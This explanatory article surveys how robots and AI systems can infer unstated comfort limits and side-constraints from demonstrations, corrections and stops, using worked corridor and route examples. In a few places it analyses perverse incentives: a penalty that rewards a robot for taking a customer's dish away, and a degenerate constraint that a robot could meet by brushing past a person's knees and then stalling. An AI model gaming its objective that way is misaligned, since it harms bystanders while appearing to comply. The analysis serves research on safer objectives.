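# Learning unstated user limits from indirect feedback: soft side-constraints for deployed AI systems

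## What is a soft side-constraint, and why is it hard to write by hand?

A robot is asked to carry a cup of coffee to the room at the end of a corridor, past a person who sits reading by the wall. The request doesn't specify how close the robot may come to the person's knees, or whether the cup may pass over the book. Most people would object if the robot passed ten centimetres away, even if it touched nothing. The robot earns its task reward, the score for the job itself, by delivering the cup. A limit on how it may do the job is called a side-constraint. The side-constraint here is a comfort margin, the space a person wants beyond what is needed to avoid a collision. A software agent also has a side-constraint when it tidies a folder and should leave certain files alone. People seldom state such limits, so researchers in robotics and machine learning try to infer them from what people do.

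*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) helps explain why people leave these limits unsaid. It splits the reward a designer would ideally write into a part for the task and a part for conduct in the environment, whatever the task. The task part comes to mind easily because it is the reason the designer is building the system. The environment part has to cover everything else that could happen, and most of it concerns things that should stay as they are. The paper connects this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence. A description of what an action changes is incomplete unless it also covers everything the action leaves alone. Someone who asks for coffee would therefore have to add that the book, the knees, the rug and the sleeping dog should be left undisturbed.

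Other limits are hard to state even when somebody tries. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the gap that drivers leave when they merge on a highway. The gap can be smaller in slow, dense traffic, but it has to be larger at high speed or in bad weather. An experienced driver leaves the right gap without a formula for it.

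A system that lacks such a limit can do its job well and still cause a negative side effect, an unwanted result that its task reward does not measure. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, trace these effects to models and objectives that leave out parts of the world the system's actions affect. In their example, engineers have tested that a self-driving car yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules, but it still drives through a puddle at full speed and soaks the people on the pavement. This is optimal for a car that minimises travel time, so a better optimiser would not help.

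### The constrained decision problem

The usual mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$ (where the robot and the person are, how full the cup is) and the system takes an action $a_t$, such as a movement. The action earns a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ and leads, with some probability, to the next state. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A side-constraint adds a cost function $c(s, a)$, which scores how far a state or action goes against the limit, and a ceiling $\beta$ on the total:

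$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \beta .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over runs under the policy, and the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, gives later steps less weight. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety limit and count this one among the most popular. It is popular partly because total cost has the same form as total reward, so algorithms built for one carry over to the other.

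Summing cost over a run suits some limits better than others. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose energy use must stay within its battery's charge until it reaches a charging station. The car can use a lot of energy on one hill if it saves energy elsewhere. But keeping a generous distance before and after does not make up for brushing against a person's elbow. A comfort margin therefore needs a limit at every time step, or a cost that records only the closest approach.

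### Hard limits and three kinds of soft ones

A hard constraint must hold in every run. Liu and colleagues explain that, in the formula above, this means setting $\beta$ to the lowest possible cost of a run, normally zero. Because cost is never negative, the average can be zero only if every run costs zero.

With a higher $\beta$ the constraint becomes soft, because it has to hold only on average. Suppose the cost is the shortfall from 1.2 m at the closest approach, and $\beta$ is 0.2 m. A robot that always passes at 1.0 m complies. So does one that passes at 1.2 m four times out of five and at 0.2 m the fifth time, though the reader by the wall would hardly want that. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows the effect in a toy problem, where each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends the run. Under a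 limit of 5 that must hold with probability one, the best policy does exactly 5 units of damage every time. Under an average limit of $c$, the best policy moves left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at each step. For $c = 5$, that policy does no damage in one run out of six and more than 10 units in about one run out of seven.

A constraint can also be soft in the sense that it must hold with a set probability. For example, the robot may come within a metre of the reader in at most 5% of runs. This limits how often the robot comes too close but not how close it comes, since 0.9 m and 0.1 m count the same. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note that this form is not equivalent to the average form, though a suitably chosen average limit can imply the probabilistic one. An inequality in Wachi and colleagues' survey shows how. The probability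 of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number per run at or below 0.05 guarantees the 5% limit. The reverse is not true, because a robot that gets stuck beside the reader for 50 steps in one run out of 100 has only a 1% chance of an unsafe run but an expected count of 0.5 unsafe steps. The probabilistic form can be used on real machines. Mestres and colleagues trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone with their method, although some assumptions behind their guarantees do not hold in the practical version.

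In the remaining sense of soft, the limit holds until keeping it would sacrifice too much task reward. The system maximises the expected total of $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is task reward, $c$ is cost, and $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty weight. Cost has no ceiling, so the system goes past the limit whenever doing so gains more than $\lambda$ in task reward per unit of cost.

Prices and ceilings are related through the Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum, $\lambda^*$, which is the rate at which the best achievable task reward would rise if the ceiling rose slightly. Liu and colleagues show how to turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one with reward $r - \lambda^* c$. This can make the choice between a price and a ceiling seem like a matter of taste.

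### A price and a ceiling in two corridors

Suppose that passing the reader at clearance $d$ metres costs the robot $k d^2$ seconds of detour, and that the reader's discomfort is the shortfall, $1.2 - d$, for any $d$ below 1.2. The constant $k$ describes the corridor: 4 in an easy one, 16 in one where furniture makes swerving slow. With a penalty of 8 seconds per metre of shortfall, the robot minimises

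$$k d^2 + 8\,(1.2 - d).$$

The derivative, $2kd - 8$, is zero at $d = 8/(2k)$, which is 1.0 m in the easy corridor and 0.25 m in the cluttered one. The robot passes the reader at a quarter of the distance in the cluttered corridor, even though the penalty and the reader are the same.

A ceiling of 0.2 m on the shortfall keeps the robot at 1.0 m in both places, but the delay from extra clearance differs. At clearance $d$, the detour grows by $2kd$ seconds per metre of added clearance, which is 8 in the easy corridor and 32 in the cluttered one. A designer could also cap the delay and let the robot use it to gain clearance. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe this arrangement from earlier work, in which the task comes first and the system reduces side effects within a set slack, the amount of task performance it may give up. With a slack of 4 seconds, the results fall in between.

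| Rule | Easy corridor ($k=4$) | Cluttered corridor ($k=16$) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 8 s per metre of shortfall | 1.0 m clearance, 4 s detour, price 8 | 0.25 m clearance, 1 s detour, price 8 |
| Shortfall of at most 0.2 m | 1.0 m clearance, 4 s detour, price 8 | 1.0 m clearance, 16 s detour, price 32 |
| Detour of at most 4 s | 1.0 m clearance, 4 s detour, price 8 | 0.5 m clearance, 4 s detour, price 16 |

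The three rules look the same in the easy corridor, but in the cluttered one, the correct rule depends on what the reader wants. A reader who mildly likes space and is waiting for the coffee may well prefer a close pass to a 16-second detour, while one who flinches at anything nearer than a metre will flinch just as much when a bookcase is in the way.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar distinction. They recommend penalties for soft preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements, and they argue that engineers too often use penalties where they need constraints. They point out that a ceiling is in the units of the thing it limits and that anyone can check it. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. A standard method meets a ceiling without requiring anyone to guess the penalty weight.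 It adjusts this weight, called the multiplier, during training, raising it while the system violates the limit and lowering it when the system is below the limit. In the corridors, the multiplier would settle at 8 and at 32.

The corridor is an easy case because its curves are convex and, for each value of $k$, some penalty weight gives the right answer. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which no weight does. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. If a penalty $\lambda \sin x$ replaces the ceiling, any weight $\lambda$ below 1 sends $x$ to $\pi/2$, as if there were no limit, any weight above 1 sends it to 0, and no weight gives $\arcsin \epsilon$.

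Reinforcement learning can get around this by randomising the policy. A policy that picks $\pi/2$ in a share $\epsilon$ of runs and 0 in the rest meets the ceiling on average. Lower scores are better, and its average of $1-\epsilon$ beats the steady answer's $\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$. In theory, such mixtures make penalty weights and ceilings correspond. For the person by the wall, though, they mean a robot that keeps its average within the ceiling by sometimes ignoring the limit completely.

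### What goes wrong with hand-written penalties

The most obvious way to fail when writing constraints by hand is to forget one. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Many side effects do not interfere with the task, so testing only whether the system finished the job will not reveal them. Others appear only when the setting changes. In South Korea, a robot vacuum caught the hair of a woman who was sleeping on the floor, a problem discovered only after the product was in use in Asia.

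A designer who remembers to include an item must still choose its weight. There is no natural way to convert seconds of delay into metres of discomfort, and a weight that works on one task may fail on the next. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. Adjusting the multiplier during training hit the target for 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid. They acknowledge that a finer search might find a weight that works, but for a deployed robot, each try in such a search is a period of wrong behaviour. Lindner and colleagues describe the common practice of starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the system does its job. They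 warn that a single reduction can take the system from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

Tolerance for side effects also varies between users and cultures, as Saisubramanian and colleagues stress, and a development team may differ from its customers in both personal tolerance and culture. The 1.2 m in the corridor example was arbitrary. A colleague of the reader might accept half that, and the reader might want more when the cup is full.

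### Penalties that need no list

One response is to penalise change in general instead of listing each limit. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) builds such penalties from two parts, a baseline state $s'_t$ and a measure $d$ of how far the present state $s_t$ deviates from it. The system receives the reward $r - \lambda\, d(s_t; s'_t)$. The simplest baseline is the starting state, so the system is penalised for anything it leaves different from how it found it.

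The other general-purpose penalty concerns lost options. Define the reachability $R(x; y)$ of state $y$ from state $x$ as the best achievable expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps the journey takes; it is 1 if the system is already there and 0 if it can never arrive. Relative reachability is then the average loss of reachability over all states in the set $S$, compared with the baseline:

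$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

If we track only whether each vase is whole or broken, a room with three vases has eight possible states. We set $\gamma$ to 1, so that only whether the robot can reach a state matters. With all three vases whole, the robot can reach all eight states. After it breaks one vase, four remain reachable and the penalty is 4/8. After it breaks all three, one remains and the penalty is 7/8. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can get back to the starting state, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the others.

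Neither penalty distinguishes the changes people want from the ones they don't. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which both changes the starting state and makes some states permanently unreachable, so both penalties apply. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the penalty's weight to separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. The designer still has to choose a weight low enough that the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, but high enough that saving a few seconds by walking through a vase does not.

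The starting-state baseline also causes problems when the robot is not the only thing changing the environment. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state can never be restored, so the penalty gives the robot an incentive to take the dish away first. Comparing instead with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing removes this incentive but can create another. If the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase before it falls off the end of the belt, it then has a reason to put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems in their gridworlds by comparing the result of each action with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing at that step alone.

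However, no baseline supplies the missing values. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant that is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The plant may use a reaction that produces little waste, most of it toxic, instead of one that produces more waste that is harmless. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't fix this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a lower one leaves the risk of toxic waste.

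In the corridor, the two penalties have the opposite problem. They penalize breaking eggs, but they don't penalize the robot for passing ten centimetres from the reader's knees. Once it has passed, the book, the chair and the reader are where they were and every state is as reachable as before, so both penalties, applied to the room, are zero.

### Reading a limit from what people do

What the penalties lack is evidence from the person concerned, and much of it is available without asking. Indirect feedback is evidence of a preference that the person did not state as a rule: a demonstration, a stop, a glance, an edit, the way somebody left a room. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, bring many of these signals under one model. It treats whatever the person did as a noisy choice from a set of options $O$, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

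$$P(o^* \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\, r(\psi(o^*))\big)}{\sum_{o \in O} \exp\big(\alpha\, r(\psi(o))\big)} .$$

Here $r$ scores a whole run of the robot as the person would, counting both the task and the unstated limits. The grounding function $\psi$ maps each option, such as pressing a button, to the robot behaviour that follows from it, because only runs have a reward. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures the person's rationality. They pick at random when it is zero and almost always pick the best option when it is large. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a candidate $r$ given the choice $o^*$ is proportional to $P(o^* \mid r)$ times the prior probability of $r$.

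To apply the formula to the cluttered corridor, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 per second and the robot considers two candidates equally likely: the reader finds a metre of shortfall as bad as 8 seconds of delay, or as bad as 32.

For a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have taken, and $\psi$ leaves them unchanged. To keep the sums short, this example uses only two paths, at 0.25 m and at 1.0 m. If the discomfort weight is 8, the near path totals 8.6 seconds (1 of detour, 7.6 of discomfort) and the far path 17.6. If the weight is 32, the totals are 31.4 and 22.4. The far path is therefore 9 seconds worse at the lower weight and 9 seconds better at the higher one. Someone with the higher weight would take it with probability $1/(1+e^{-1.8})$, about 86%, and someone with the lower weight with probability 14%. When the reader carries a cup past a colleague at 1.0 m, the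 probability the robot assigns to the higher weight rises from 50% to 86%. A second, independent demonstration would raise it to 97%.

A correction is a push on the robot while it moves. The options are all the pushes the person could have given, and $\psi$ maps each one to the robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position. If the person can only leave the robot on course for 0.25 m or push it out to 1.0 m, the arithmetic is the same as for the demonstration. With more options, corrections and demonstrations differ. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot must cross a room with a rug in it. A demonstration shows both that the rug is off limits and where the goal is, while a correction shows only that the rug is off limits, because every corrected path still ends at the goal.

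Pressing the stop button is informative because the user could have done nothing instead. Pressing it maps to a run in which the robot halts and stays put, and doing nothing maps to the run the robot had planned. Suppose the robot plans to pass someone at 0.25 m, the stop halts it before it comes near anyone, and undelivered coffee is as bad as 20 seconds of delay. Letting the robot carry on is then as bad as 8.6 seconds of delay if the penalty weight is 8, and 31.4 seconds if it is 32. The stop raises the robot's belief in the higher weight to 91%, but the robot still can't tell from it what clearance would have been acceptable.

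By the same reasoning, not pressing the button is also a choice, so a robot that passes at 0.25 m without protest should assign the same 91% probability to the reader hardly minding. That holds only if the reader was watching and knew about the button. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes the set of options, so the designer has to assume it, and that with a wrong model of the person the robot may end up with a worse reward function than one written by hand. The designer also has to assume the candidates. If the reader's real worry is hot coffee above the book, and neither candidate has a term for that, the robot can't learn it however many times the reader stops it. And if a table blocked the near side of the corridor during the demonstration, so that 1.0 m was the only way through, the reader's path carried no information about how much the reader minds a close pass, but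 the robot would still have moved to 86%.

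## What do demonstrations reveal about a limit that nobody stated?

A demonstration is evidence of a limit when the demonstrator gave something up. Suppose someone carries a cup of coffee past a seated colleague at a distance of 1.0 m, when a path at 0.25 m would have been a few seconds quicker. If that person wanted the coffee delivered quickly and knew about the shorter path, something other than the task ruled it out. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses this reasoning to infer unknown constraints from the behaviour of someone who obeyed them. This requires calculating which routes would have scored better, so most methods in the field take the task reward as given and treat only the constraint as unknown.

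Liu and colleagues give two reasons not to copy the demonstrator's actions, though copying would be simpler. A copier's small errors take it off the demonstrated path, where it has no examples to follow and its errors accumulate. A copied policy is also hard to transfer to surroundings that behave differently. A limit is easier to reuse. For example, a robot that has learned to stay a metre away from people can apply the same cost function when it next carries a tray or vacuums the floor.

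### Solve, compare, raise the cost, repeat

The standard loop has four steps:

1. Find the best policy for the task under the current constraint, which at the start forbids nothing.
2. Compare where that policy goes with where the demonstrator went.
3. Raise the cost of the states and actions that only the learner uses.
4. Return to the first step, and stop once the learner reproduces the demonstrations.

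Liu and colleagues illustrate the loop with an agent that looks for the shortest path across a grid, while the expert's path bends around a region in the middle. In the first round, the agent cuts straight across. The expert never entered the cells on that line, so the algorithm marks them as forbidden. In the second round, the agent finds the next-shortest path, which crosses other cells the expert avoided, and the algorithm marks those too. This continues until the agent's best remaining path is the expert's. The algorithm marks only cells on paths the agent had reason to try, so a forbidden region in a far corner of the grid stays unmarked.

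### Three routes and five trips

The noisy-choice model, in which better options are exponentially more likely, puts numbers on this. Suppose three routes lead to the same room, with task rewards of −2 for route A, −3 for B and −8 for C, and set the rationality coefficient to 1. The person makes five trips and takes B every time. Without any constraint, the probability of B on one trip is

$$\frac{e^{-3}}{e^{-2}+e^{-3}+e^{-8}} \approx 0.27,$$

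so five in a row would be a surprise. Forbidding a route removes its term from the sum and makes the remaining routes likelier.

| Constraint | Chance of B on one trip | Chance of B on all five | Compared with no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 0.139% | 1 |
| A forbidden | 99.3% | 96.7% | about 690 times likelier |
| C forbidden | 26.9% | 0.141% | about 1.01 times likelier |
| A and C forbidden | 100% | 100% | about 720 times likelier |

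The five trips carry almost no information about whether the person objects to route C, because C scores so badly that they would hardly ever have taken it anyway. This is true even if they object to C far more strongly than to route A. Demonstrations reveal a limit only where it kept the person from doing something they would otherwise have done. Once the learner has ruled out A, each further trip along B strengthens the case against C by a factor of only 1.0067, so it would take about 970 such trips to make that case as strong as the case against A was after five.

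The numbers depend on how rational the learner assumes the person is. With a rationality coefficient of 0.2, the same five trips make a ban on A only 24 times as likely as no constraint, while the figure for C rises to 2.2. A person who often picks poor routes would sometimes enter C if it were allowed, so their avoiding it is slightly stronger evidence of a ban.

The last row of the table shows a problem with going by likelihood alone, since forbidding everything the person did not do always fits the data best. Scobee and Sastry introduced maximum-likelihood constraint inference in 2019, in which the learner looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable and gives zero probability to any behaviour that breaks them. To avoid forbidding everything, such methods look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning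 to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out that checking every combination is intractable, so in practice the search has to be greedy. In the example, a greedy search would ban A first. Banning C as well would improve the fit by only 3%, and the designer has to decide whether that is worth a second constraint.

### Limits that hold on average

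A ban in this hard sense is brittle. If the person once takes route A because somebody has blocked B, a learner that looks for hard constraints must conclude that A was never forbidden. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, therefore learn constraints that are soft in the sense of holding on average over runs. Write $J(\pi, f)$ for the expected discounted total of $f$ over a run under policy $\pi$, and $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator's policy. Their procedure keeps a growing set $\Pi$ of policies and alternates between two optimisations:

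$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, r) \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; J(\pi, c) \le \beta, \qquad \text{then add } \pi^* \text{ to } \Pi;$$

$$c^* = \arg\max_{c}\, \min_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi, c) \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; J(\pi_E, c) \le \beta .$$

Each round has two steps. The first finds the policy that earns the most task reward within the current limit. The second changes the cost function to make the lowest cost among the policies found so far as high as possible, while keeping the demonstrator's average cost within the ceiling $\beta$. A policy that earned more task reward than the demonstrator then exceeds the ceiling, so the first step has to find another in the next round.

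Gaurav and colleagues prove that the alternation ends with a policy that produces the same runs as the demonstrator's, if no other policy earns exactly the same expected reward. The version they run lacks this guarantee because it replaces the inner minimum, which is hard to compute, with a mixture of past policies, weighted toward those that behave least like the demonstrator.

The method assumes that the task reward and the ceiling are known and that there is a single constraint. It also needs somewhere to train a new policy in every round, which for a robot means a simulator. The choice of ceiling, $\beta$, can affect what the method learns. When Gaurav and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99 in their grid tests, the learned cost function marked more states as costly and matched the true one less well. The choice would not matter if the learned cost could take any value,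 because multiplying the cost and the ceiling by the same number leaves the constraint unchanged. However, their network keeps the cost between 0 and 1.

On four small simulated tasks with a known constraint, the mean squared error between the learned and the true cost was between 0.02 and 0.08. For an earlier method by Malik and colleagues, which learns hard constraints, it was between 0.11 and 0.27. Some randomness in the demonstrations helped. When the demonstrator's moves in one of the grids slipped in a random direction 10% of the time, the error fell from 0.08 to 0.02, because the runs covered more of the grid. When they slipped 50% of the time, the error rose back to 0.08. A more accurate constraint did not always produce behaviour closer to the expert's. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the method of Malik and colleagues learned a much less accurate constraint but matched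 the expert's movements better.

For the highway test, Gaurav and colleagues took about 100 trajectories of real drivers from HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and gave the simulated car the task of reaching the far end of the road without a collision. The cost function received two inputs, the car's speed and the distance from its centre to the centre of the vehicle in front. The learned limit required a distance of roughly 60 to 80 m at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 125 to 150 m near 40 m/s (144 km/h), which is 3 to 4 seconds of travel at either speed. The two comparison methods gave similar distances at the lower speed but 160 to 180 m at the higher one.

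The learned gap grows with speed, as it should, but its accuracy is unknown because nobody knows the true limit those drivers observed. Gaurav and colleagues judged the three results partly by how much of the drivers' own behaviour each would have penalised. Theirs penalised the least, but a limit that forbade nothing would penalise none of it. The cost function had only two inputs, so it could not have picked up any effect of the weather.

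### A ban or a price?

Glazier and colleagues (2021) also make the constraint soft, but they do so by learning a penalty for each state, action or feature. A feature is a measured property of the situation, such as the distance to a person. According to Gaurav and colleagues, the method subtracts this penalty from the known task reward, so under the noisy-choice model, runs with a high penalty are rare but still possible.

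In the three-route example, a penalty of 5 on route A lowers its total from −2 to −7. The chance of five trips along B is then 88%, compared with 97% if A is forbidden. Five trips were enough to show that something was wrong with A, but they give little evidence about whether it is penalized or forbidden. If building work lowered the scores of B and C to −20 one day, a robot that had learned the penalty would nearly always take A, while one that had learned the ban never would. To find out which the person wants, the learner would need to see them on a day like that. The method of Gaurav and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because assuming a ceiling settles the question in advance.

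### What the slope of the task reward shows

Researchers in optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system to minimize a chosen quantity, approached the same problem through the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a well-behaved constrained problem. At that solution, any small change that would improve the score would break a limit. Each limit has a Lagrange multiplier, which is zero if the solution doesn't touch the limit, because relaxing that limit would gain nothing.

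In the corridor, where clearance $d$ costs $k d^2$ seconds, suppose the person demonstrating keeps at least an unknown margin $m$, so that $m - d \le 0$. The conditions are

$$2kd - \lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\,(m - d) = 0 .$$

If the person passes at 1.0 m in the easy corridor, where $k$ is 4, the first condition gives $\lambda = 8$, which means that moving closer would have saved time at a rate of 8 seconds per metre. Since $\lambda$ is positive, the last condition can hold only if $m$ equals $d$, so the margin is exactly 1.0 m. Without knowing that a closer pass would have been faster, we could conclude only that 1.0 m was acceptable. If furniture instead makes passing at 1.5 m quickest and the person walks there, no small change would save time, so $\lambda$ is zero and any margin up to 1.5 m is consistent with what they did.

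Constrained inverse optimal control applies this to whole trajectories. The researcher supplies the task reward, the equations of motion and a formula for the constraint with some numbers missing. A solver then searches for the missing numbers and the multipliers that bring the demonstrations as close as possible to satisfying the KKT conditions. In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) used only one demonstration for each of four simulated robots, and replaced the equations of motion with a network trained on that demonstration. For a quadcopter that had to avoid a sphere, the solver recovered the squared radius of 64 exactly. For a swimming robot, it found 0.048 where the true value was 0.04. HalfCheetah was not supposed to go back beyond position −3, and the solver put the limit at −2.98. It put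 the same limit at −2.05 for BlockedAnt, a four-legged robot whose demonstration satisfied the KKT conditions less well.

### Better routes that nobody took

Few people could write the formula for a comfort margin, even with the numbers left blank. Without a formula, the conditions on the demonstrations give little guidance about places the demonstrator never went. Some methods fill this gap with recordings of behaviour that may break the constraint, but in a home or a hospital one wants to avoid making such recordings.

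Zhang and colleagues generate the missing examples instead. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, takes 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, adds random noise to the demonstrator's actions in 64 ways, and uses the learned model of the robot's motion to predict where each altered version would lead. It also runs the original actions through the same model, so that model errors affect both sides of the comparison. Each version's score is its task reward plus the estimated value of its final state, which keeps the method from favouring a version that gains a little now but ends in a bad state. The method treats versions that outscore the demonstrator as examples of violation and trains a neural cost function to rate them that way.

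If the demonstrator did as well as the constraint allowed, any alternative that scores better must break the constraint at some step. Zhang and colleagues prove this for the case where the demonstrator is globally optimal and both the model of motion and the values for the final states are exact. None of these conditions holds exactly in practice, so they checked the invented examples against the true constraints of five simulated robots and found that between 92% and 100% contained a violation. The length of the stretch matters for limits that take time to reach. With HalfCheetah, none of the examples broke the limit at the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last.

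Invented violations alone are not enough. A cost function trained only on them ranked safe and unsafe states fairly well but set the threshold so strictly that it rejected every state in the test data, including the safe ones. One trained only on the KKT terms was too permissive on four of the five robots. When training used both, the share of states that the learned constraint allowed differed from the correct share by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 53 for invented violations alone and 23 for the KKT terms alone. The KKT terms in this version only loosely match the ones described above, because Zhang and colleagues dropped the multipliers' links between time steps after training with them broke down numerically.

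The main baseline for Counterfactual KKT was ICSDICE, a method that learns from demonstrations together with recordings that may include violations. In four simulated mazes with hidden obstacles, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions (1 is a perfect match) averaged 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. A planner using the maps learned by Counterfactual KKT was inside the true obstacles 4% to 9% of the time, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE. Part of that came from the controller, which cut across corners and was inside obstacles up to 6% of the time even with the true map.

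On the five robots, violations per 1,000 steps fell on every task, from 88 to 3 in the best case and from 83 to 54 in the weakest. These were meant to be hard constraints, so 54 violations is still a failure. The claim of learning without unsafe data holds for the cost function, which was trained only on safe demonstrations. However, the controllers in this test trained on a further 200,000 steps that could contain violations even after the learned constraint had filtered them.

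### When another reward explains the same behaviour

All of this depends on the robot assuming the right task reward. Suppose route A has a wet floor, so the person's real reward for it is −5, but the robot still assumes −2. A person with no constraint would have about a 50% chance of taking B on all five trips, yet the robot would treat those trips as evidence of 690 to 1 that A is off limits. The opposite mistake hides a real limit. If A is forbidden and its real reward is −2, but the robot assumes −5, the five trips favour a ban by less than 2 to 1.

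Researchers call this a problem of identifiability: different combinations of reward and constraint produce the same behaviour, so no amount of that behaviour can distinguish them. Liu and colleagues explain that this is why the field assumes the reward is known. But knowing the reward does not determine the constraint. The convergence proof by Gaurav and colleagues includes a cost function proportional to the task reward, which amounts to the rule "earn no more than the demonstrator did". That rule excludes every better-scoring policy without identifying what the demonstrator was avoiding. In the corridor, a robot could obey it by brushing past the reader's knees and then waiting at the door until the time was up. The theorem avoids this outcome by assuming that no other policy earns the same reward, which is false in the corridor.

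Several tasks help because a false explanation has to work for all of them. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, describe the multi-task method that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each of $K$ tasks has its own known reward, and a single cost function has to separate the learner from the demonstrator across all of them:

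$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[ J(\hat{\pi}^i, c) - J(\pi_E^i, c) \Big],$$

where $\hat{\pi}^i$ is the learner's policy on task $i$ and $\pi_E^i$ the demonstrator's. A rule against fast coffee deliveries cannot explain why the same person also walks around the reader when fetching a book or opening a window, while a margin around the reader explains all three. More tasks also give more limits a chance to bind. If the person had a second errand on which C scored −2 and A scored −8, five trips along B would make the case against C as strong as the earlier trips made the case against A. The tasks have to share the constraint, however. A person who keeps a metre away when carrying coffee may pass much closer with a book.

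Even with ideal data, the learned forbidden region can be larger than the one the person had in mind. Yang and Sibai report a proof by Qadri and colleagues that ideal multi-task learning recovers every state from which failure can no longer be avoided. For a cyclist who must not hit a wall, these states include being a few metres from it at full speed. The exact distance depends on the brakes, so a limit learned from a demonstrator who stops quickly may be too lax for a heavy robot that needs more room to stop.

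Errors about the demonstrator's aims also tend to make the learned limit too strict. Yang and Sibai assume a reference controller, a rule for how the expert would act if safety were no concern. If the expert departs from that rule while safe, for example to take a scenic path, the learned constraint forbids the places the controller would have visited but the expert didn't. Gaurav and colleagues expect the same problem with a clumsy demonstrator, because their method would infer constraints that make the clumsy behaviour the best available.

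To test the effect of a slightly wrong reward, Zhang and colleagues replaced the true task reward with a network trained to predict its value. Violations rose on all five robots, from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps on BlockedAnt and from 54 to 134 on HalfCheetah. The KKT conditions use the reward's slope, which a network can get wrong even when it predicts the value well. When they trained the network to match the slope too, violations fell to 51 on HalfCheetah but only to 67 on BlockedAnt. This fix requires the slope of the true reward, which a designer who had to estimate the reward would not have.

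### Simulated demonstrators and human ones

In nearly all of these tests, the demonstrator is itself a program that obeys a constraint the researchers wrote. Zhang and colleagues produced their maze demonstrations with a path planner that knew the obstacles. Yang and Sibai generated theirs with the same kind of controller that their learning method assumes, though they note that the method doesn't require it. Such tests allow an exact comparison between the learned and the true constraint, which isn't possible with the highway recordings of real people, where the true constraint is unknown. But the tests also guarantee much of what the inference needs, namely a demonstrator that pursues the assumed reward competently and gives up reward only because of the limit.

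Papadopoulos and Vouros are an exception because they used human demonstrators and a known cost. They collected 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation and pushing tasks with hazards. People steered the robots from a keyboard, and their runs had zero cost on every task. The learners received the task reward but not the cost.

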